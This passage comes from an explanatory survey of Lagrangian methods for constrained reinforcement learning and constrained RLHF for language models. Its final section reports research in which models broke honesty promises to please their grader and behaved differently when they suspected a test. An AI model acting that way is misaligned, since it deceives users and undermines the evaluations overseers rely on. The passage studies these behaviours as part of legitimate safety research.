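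They saw oscillation or overshoot in most Safety Gym environments with the usual update. Proportional control damped the oscillations in a button-pressing task with Doggo at all four cost limits they tried (50, 100, 150 and 200). In four environments, with four runs per setting, it also lowered the sum of positive violations during training for every K_I below 0.1. In one example, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. They show the reduction in overshoot in learning curves and don't give an overall percentage.

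*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual update with PID for PPO on two tasks. On a task where a car pushes a box, PID reduced the share of training spent above the limit from 68% to 62%, and the average violation from 21.5 to 12.4. On a task where a racing car drives to goals, it reduced the share from 81% to 72% and the average violation from 31.2 to 27.1. The differences on this task are small compared with the variation between runs.

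Raising K_I also reduces oscillation, which fits Szepesvári's advice to update the multiplier quickly. But in Stooke and colleagues' experiments, a K_I of 0.1 made the multiplier jump between extremes, and the robot earned less reward. Proportional control kept the multiplier steadier, so the robot could keep learning the task.

### Fixed and automatic multipliers

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, released October 2025, revised and retitled March 2026) tests how much the multiplier's value matters and whether automatic updates match the best fixed value. The team trained PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four with the Point robot and four with speed limits. For each task, they tried 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and chose the best one for each of two cost limits. They then compared these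 values with the usual gradient update and a PID update. Each setting had ten runs of 35 million steps, for 2,480 runs in total.

No method was consistently best. Among the methods whose average cost met the limit, the gradient update earned the most reward in seven of the 16 comparisons, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining comparison, all three exceeded the limit. Automatic updates therefore usually did at least as well as the chosen fixed value, but neither reliably met the limit. The gradient update's average cost exceeded it in four comparisons, by at most 11%. PID's exceeded it in seven, once reaching 27 against a limit of 10.

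This was a weak test of PID, because Spoor and colleagues used only one setting, with K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and no derivative term. At that setting, an excess cost of 10 adds only 0.001 to the multiplier through the proportional term, which is too little to damp much. They chose it because it is the most common in practice, and they acknowledge that other settings might do better.

Policies trained with a fixed multiplier exceeded the cost limit in seven comparisons, and their results often varied widely. In a running task with a limit of 400, their average cost was 284 with a standard deviation of 428. Cost can't be negative, so some results must have been far above the limit. Ties between policies would explain this, because at the right multiplier, policies with very different costs can be equally good, and each run may settle on a different one.

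Spoor and colleagues also plotted the return against the cost for the 25 multipliers. In one Point task, the return rose steeply with cost up to about 20 and then levelled off, so a limit of 10 is much more restrictive there than a limit of 50. For the one-legged Hopper robot, the curve was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. Policies that are optimal for fixed multipliers can't produce this shape, even in a restricted policy class, because they always lie on a concave curve. Training may not have found the best policy for some multipliers, or the shape may come from the smoothing that Spoor and colleagues applied to noisy results. Their code also rescales the cost gradient during training, so the weight on the cost isn't quite constant even when the multiplier is fixed.

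Even a method whose average cost meets the limit may produce many policies that don't. In one button task with a limit of 25, PID had an average cost of 24.9 and a standard deviation of 8.4. If the results are roughly symmetric around the average, nearly half of the policies exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues suggest designers might train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

### Other explanations of the instability

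Zhang and colleagues attribute the oscillation to lag. As the policy learns to earn more reward, its cost keeps drifting, and an integral update responds only after violations have built up. They use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates this drift from recent changes in cost and adjusts the multiplier to cancel it. The controller's target starts at the robot's current cost and moves smoothly to the limit.

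On the two tasks above, PPO with ADRC spent 42% and 47% of training over the limit, compared with 62% and 72% for PID. On the driving task, removing either part of the method made the results worse, though still better than with PID. The stability analysis is less convincing because it assumes that the multiplier changes the cost's acceleration with a constant, known strength, and a neural network isn't guaranteed to respond this way. The sign in the printed equation must also be reversed for the update rule to make sense, because as written, a higher multiplier pushes the cost up.

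A single multiplier applies the same penalty weight in every state, although a designer may want a separate limit for each one. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a network that outputs a multiplier for each state. They also blame lag, but argue that the network makes it worse. Raising the multiplier at a hazard can raise it in safe states nearby, and when the policy stops visiting a dangerous state, the network may lose the penalty it had learned there.

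The method adds a quadratic penalty and trains the network to reproduce a calculated target for each state's multiplier. It had the best combination of return and cost in learning curves from eight tasks, with five runs each. A version that adjusted the network by ordinary gradient ascent oscillated more. The convergence theorem assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly and that expected reward is concave in the policy. The example with two doors contradicts the second assumption.

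The theory in Zhang and colleagues covers states from which the agent never incurs a cost, but the experiments allow an expected discounted cost of up to 0.1 from each state. With γ = 0.99, this limit allows a collision with cost 1 that is certain to happen 230 steps later.

Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, instead attribute the problem to the shape of the estimated Lagrangian. It has many peaks and valleys as a function of the action, and errors in the cost estimates distort it further. A policy with the usual bell-shaped distribution over actions can get stuck around a poor one. They replace it with a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps. Such a policy can pass an obstacle on either side without also choosing the actions in between.

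Even with the richer policy, the multiplier oscillated under the ordinary Lagrangian and the robot kept breaking the limit. Adding a quadratic penalty made training much steadier. The same kind of penalty did not consistently help policies with a bell-shaped action distribution, so the richer policy and the penalty both seem to matter in these experiments.

The penalty used by Cheng and colleagues can change the optimal policy, although they state that it does not. They penalise each action according to how far its own expected cost is from the limit, whereas the usual augmented Lagrangian penalises the policy's average cost. In the two-action problem with a limit of 0.3, the actions tie when the Lagrange multiplier is 1. With ρ = 1, their penalty then subtracts 0.245 from the value of the risky action and 0.045 from that of the safe one, so the agent always chooses the safe action and earns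 no reward. The optimal policy takes the risky action 30% of the time.

### Where the assumptions fail

The theorems for known environments assume exact gradients, but PPO estimates them from a batch. Spoor and colleagues used batches of 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 50, the average over 20 episodes has a standard error of about 11, which is almost half of a cost limit of 25. The multiplier therefore responds partly to noise. Noisy estimates make the learning curve for cost jagged and produce large differences between runs that differ only in their random seed. The policy and multiplier updates may also follow different Lagrangians. In the method of Stooke and colleagues, the policy update discounts future costs by a factor of 0.99 per step, while the multiplier responds to the undiscounted total.

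When the policy class is too restricted, the cost may settle at the limit while the return stays low however long training continues. Training that gets stuck, as probably happened with Doggo, produces the same curve. A larger network can help to tell these cases apart, though it may get stuck as well.

Rare harms are a more serious problem, because the learning curve may not show them at all. Suppose a policy causes a serious accident in one run out of 10,000. The probability that 1,000 independent test runs include no accident is

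(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905.

About 90% of such tests would therefore measure a cost of zero. The other 10% would measure an accident rate of at least one in 1,000, which is ten times the true rate.

The problem also affects training. Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots for ten million steps, or 10,000 episodes. If one episode in 10,000 had an accident, there would be a 37% chance of no accidents during training, and a batch of 20 episodes would have only about a 0.2% chance of containing one. The cost curve would stay at zero with perhaps a single spike, and between accidents the multiplier would fall or stay at zero. Safety Gym doesn't test this case, because its robots meet hazards all the time.

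The theorems also assume that deployment conditions match training conditions, except those for worst-case methods, which need a set of possible environments. Random layouts force the robot to handle new arrangements of hazards, but in the standard test the training and test layouts come from the same distribution. A learning curve measured under training conditions can't show what happens when that distribution changes. Ray and colleagues suggest two tests. The first keeps the task but changes the safety requirements, for example from sparse to dense hazards. The second changes the task but keeps the safety requirements, which would show whether the robot forgets how to avoid hazards while learning the new task.

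Violations during learning appear as a cost curve above the limit, often early in training. OpenAI released Safety Gym to encourage algorithms that are safe even while learning, but current methods are far from this. In the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues, even the method that spent the smallest share of training above the limit was above it for 29% of training. That method combined ADRC with trust region policy optimisation, which is related to PPO.

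Ray and colleagues measure harm during learning by the average cost per step over all of training. This counts every unsafe step, but cautious episodes can offset dangerous ones, as in the weak violation. They acknowledge that a run with large oscillations can score the same as a steady one. Stooke and colleagues instead add up only the excess above the limit, which corresponds to the strong violation. Ray and colleagues explain that an algorithm that neither stores past experience nor learns a model of its environment must keep encountering hazards to learn about them.

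## Constrained training of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. We can describe this as a CMDP in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far and each action adds a token. Most work on constrained training scores only the finished response, so we can also treat the whole response y to a prompt x as a single action, with the prompts as the starting states.

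In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to score well on the reward model. Constrained versions add a second learned score for harm, c(x, y), usually scaled so that positive values mean harmful. The problem is to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

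where the averages are over prompts and responses, π_ref is the model before this stage of training, and β is a positive constant. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the responses of π. It is zero if the two models are the same, and it grows as π concentrates on responses that π_ref rarely gives. Designers include this penalty partly because the learned scores are imperfect, and a model that moves far from its starting point can exploit their errors.

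### One optimal policy for each multiplier

The divergence penalty also breaks the tie between policies. For any fixed multiplier λ, the only policy that maximises the Lagrangian is

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. To check this, we take logarithms and substitute for π_ref in the Lagrangian, which gives

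L(π, λ) = β E[ln Z_λ(x)] + λd − β KL(π, π_λ).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is largest when π = π_λ. The first two terms therefore together equal the dual function D(λ).

In the two-action problem, suppose the starting model takes the risky action 80% of the time, and β is 0.1. With multiplier λ, the odds of the risky action are 4e^((1 − λ)/0.1). The odds are even at λ = 1 + 0.1 · ln 4, or about 1.139, so the only optimal policy at that λ takes the risky action with probability p = 1/2. If β is very small, all values of p are nearly tied at λ = 1, and a small change in λ changes p greatly. With β = 0.001, p falls from 0.8 at λ = 1 to about 0.0002 at λ = 1.01. Entropy regularisation works the same way, except that it pulls the policy towards uniform randomness instead of the starting model.

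### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first work to combine RLHF with a constrained method of this kind. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harm separately, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The team trained a cost model on these labels and on comparisons of which response was more harmful, so that a score of zero separated safe responses from harmful ones.

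Dai and colleagues originally aimed to keep the score of every response at or below zero. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead, with an adjustable constant to make the limit stricter. They then trained the model with PPO and a learned multiplier.

Training started with Alpaca-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts. After three rounds, the figure was 2.45%. People also found the final model more helpful, by a margin that corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original.

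This improvement can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because each round also brought new human judgements, and from the second round researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. A comparison with seven fixed weights on the harm score is more informative. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, which judged the responses, still preferred those from the model with the learned multiplier. In theory, the right fixed weight gives the same policy as the learned multiplier once a divergence penalty breaks ties between equally good policies, so a finer search might have found a weight that did as well.

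### Calculating the multiplier before training

A primal-dual method must keep retraining a large model as the multiplier changes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid this by using the formula for D(λ). Since Z_λ(x) is the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over the starting model's responses, they can estimate D without training the model. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them, and found the multiplier that minimises D. They then trained the model once, with r − λc as the reward.

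In tests, the trained models nearly met all eight safety targets, and the calculation predicted their average safety scores well. The calculation is less reliable when the best policy relies on responses that the starting model rarely gives. If a response has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it will be missing from the 128 samples for about 99% of prompts.

The formula for π_λ also assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses. A network can only approximate it, which may create a duality gap, as with the restricted policy classes discussed earlier. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to turn questions into database queries, proves that the gap depends on the size of this approximation error and is zero when the error is zero. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) bounds the gap in similar terms. These results are reassuring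 for large networks, but nobody can measure the error for a real language model, because that would require comparing the model with every possible policy.

Even when the gap is small, training may not find the best network, because the problem is concave in the response probabilities but not in the network's weights. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives this lack of concavity as the reason its guarantees don't yet extend to parametrised policies. The basic method can also oscillate even when the optimum is unique, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this with optimistic updates.

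### Averaging over prompts

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts. Ninety of its answers have a harm score of −1, and the other ten have a score of +5. The average is

(90 × (−1) + 10 × 5)/100 = −0.4,

so the model meets a limit of zero although one prompt in ten gets a harmful answer. With these scores, up to one answer in six could be harmful. The harm also falls on particular people, because anyone who asks one of those ten prompts gets a harmful answer. If such prompts make up 20% of what users ask after release, the average rises to +0.2 and the same model breaks the limit.

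A stricter limit on the average score helps only if the scores of safe answers have a known lower bound. If no answer scores below −1 and every harmful one scores +5, a limit of −0.94 keeps the share of harmful answers to at most 1%. Without a lower bound, a model can offset harmful answers by being needlessly cautious in others. For example, if 90 safe answers scored −10 each and ten harmful ones scored +5 each, the average would be −8.5, which meets the limit even though 10% of the answers are harmful.

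Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method, RePO, replaces each harm score c with max(c, 0), so safe answers no longer offset harmful ones. In the example, this raises the average from −0.4 to 0.5, above the limit of zero. Answers that score zero or less affect only the reward part of the update, while harmful answers also incur a penalty. The penalty weight rises, up to a cap, whenever a batch contains a harmful answer, and it never falls.

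Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. The table shows the change in helpfulness relative to the starting model. A cost model provided the harm scores, and GPT-4 judged safety separately, mostly on other prompts.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness score | Average harm score | Harm score at or below 0 | Safe according to GPT-4 |
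|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 81% | 60% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 54% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

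The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is an example of the averaging problem. Its average harm score is far below zero, but 23% of its responses score above zero.

RePO was more helpful than Safe RLHF in both tests, even though its limit is stricter. A stricter limit can't raise the best achievable value of the objective, because every policy that keeps all responses within the limit also keeps the average within it. The difference probably comes from training. The Safe RLHF models had average harm scores of −12.50 and −6.92, so they seem to have given up more helpfulness than a limit of zero required. On the Llama model, RePO was 2.74 points less helpful than SACPO, but SACPO's average harm score exceeded the limit.

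Under a divergence penalty, no finite penalty weight makes the model meet the per-response limit exactly. The formula for π_λ multiplies the starting model's probabilities by positive numbers, so any harmful response that the starting model can give keeps a positive probability. Slater's condition also fails, as it does whenever the limit is zero and the cost is never negative. RePO therefore reduces the share of harmful answers but is not guaranteed to eliminate them.

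*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents a method that guarantees, with high probability, that the trained model meets its limit on the average harm score. This addresses the risk that a model passes only because of a lucky sample, but the model with ten harmful answers in 100 could still pass. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a newer method called RAD constrains the distribution of harm scores and not just the average. The same paper proposes a method that trades reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

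### Enforcing a limit during generation

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep harm within a limit on almost every response. Its method, InferenceGuard, adds the remaining harm budget to the state, as Sootla and colleagues did for control tasks. It assumes that the cost of each token is never negative, so a reassuring sentence can't make up for a harmful one. While the model writes, a search procedure considers several possible continuations and avoids those that would use up the budget, based on cost scores or a small network that predicts the scores.

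The theorem extends Sootla and colleagues' guarantee of safety with probability 1 to language models, again provided a safe policy exists. In the experiments, 91.04% of responses were safe when the method started from Alpaca-7B, and 100% when it started from Beaver-7B-v3, the model from the third round of Safe RLHF.

The result for Alpaca-7B falls well short of the theorem because the search can only select from the continuations it evaluates. Suppose 90% of a model's possible answers to some prompt are harmful, and the program samples 16 of them independently. The probability that all 16 are harmful is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. A designer could return a fixed refusal in such cases, which would respect the limit but not give the user a useful answer. Searching also takes extra computation for every response, whereas training is done only once.

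### Errors in the harm score

All of these methods limit a measured score, which can differ from actual harm. In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 95.62% of test responses as safe or harmful, but this fell to about 85% in the next two rounds. It correctly picked the more harmful of two responses about 75% of the time. The human judgements used to train it were also uncertain, since crowdworkers agreed with each other on only 66.53% of safety comparisons.

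Huang and colleagues prove that the loss of reward and the violation of the limit are at most proportional to the errors in the learned scores. However, they measure these errors on the starting model's responses, and training changes which responses are common. Suppose the starting model gives one kind of harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, and the cost model underestimates that answer's harm by 10 points but is otherwise exact. The error, as the theorem measures it, is then only about 0.14. If the answer's net score r − λc is 1 higher than that of every other answer and β is 0.1, training multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The harmful answer then makes up 69% of responses, and the true average harm is 6.9 points above the measured average. The theorem still holds, but its unspecified constant must be at least about 49 in this case.

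Peng and colleagues used the same cost model to train with RePO and to score the results, which is also some reason for caution. The cost model rated 96% of the trained Alpaca model's responses safe, while GPT-4 rated 72% safe on different prompts. This gap doesn't prove that the trained model exploited errors in the cost model, because the prompts differed and GPT-4 had also rated the starting model less safe than the cost model had. An independent check on the same prompts would be more informative.

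The reward score has the same weakness. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold-standard" model in place of human judges to study how optimising a learned reward too far can lower the true reward. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to prevent this. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One score measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and another whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged quality with several other automatic measures instead of human ratings.

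As training raised either score, quality first improved and then got worse. Moskovitz and colleagues estimated the pair of scores at which quality peaked, and trained the model to reach both while staying as close as possible to the original GPT-2. This method gave the best quality of those they tried and remained stable when they trained three times as long. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower made the results worse.

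A limit can thus keep a score within the range where it is a useful guide to true quality. But the designer needs some way to measure that quality to find the range, and for rare, serious harms there may be few examples to learn from. The experiment also covered only one task and two scores.

### Models that respond to the grader

A trained model may also learn about the process that scores it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning without safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader, the automated process that scores responses, rewards completing the task even at the expense of honesty, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said the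 reverse.

They then gave the models a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also tended more, on average, to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers as training progressed, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others.

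This experiment shows why meeting a learned harm limit is weak evidence about a model's aims. A cost model is also a grader, and as long as it scores harm correctly, a policy that avoids harm gets the same scores as one that avoids whatever the cost model penalises. The two policies differ when the cost model is wrong or when the model predicts that its output won't be scored. Raising the multiplier doesn't separate them, because it only increases the weight on the measured score. The experiment didn't involve constrained training, so it doesn't show whether a learned harm limit makes a model more or less attentive to its grader.

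Tests after training have a related problem, because a model may behave differently when it recognises them. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that interpreted a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's as a test. In one, GPT-5.5 wrote its code in the style the user wanted, not the one the grader preferred. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens or whether constrained training affects it. But an estimate of average harm assumes that the model treats test prompts like real ones. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers when it suspects a test, but gives harmful answers to 10% of other prompts. If it recognises every test prompt, the measured rate will be zero, however many prompts the designer uses.
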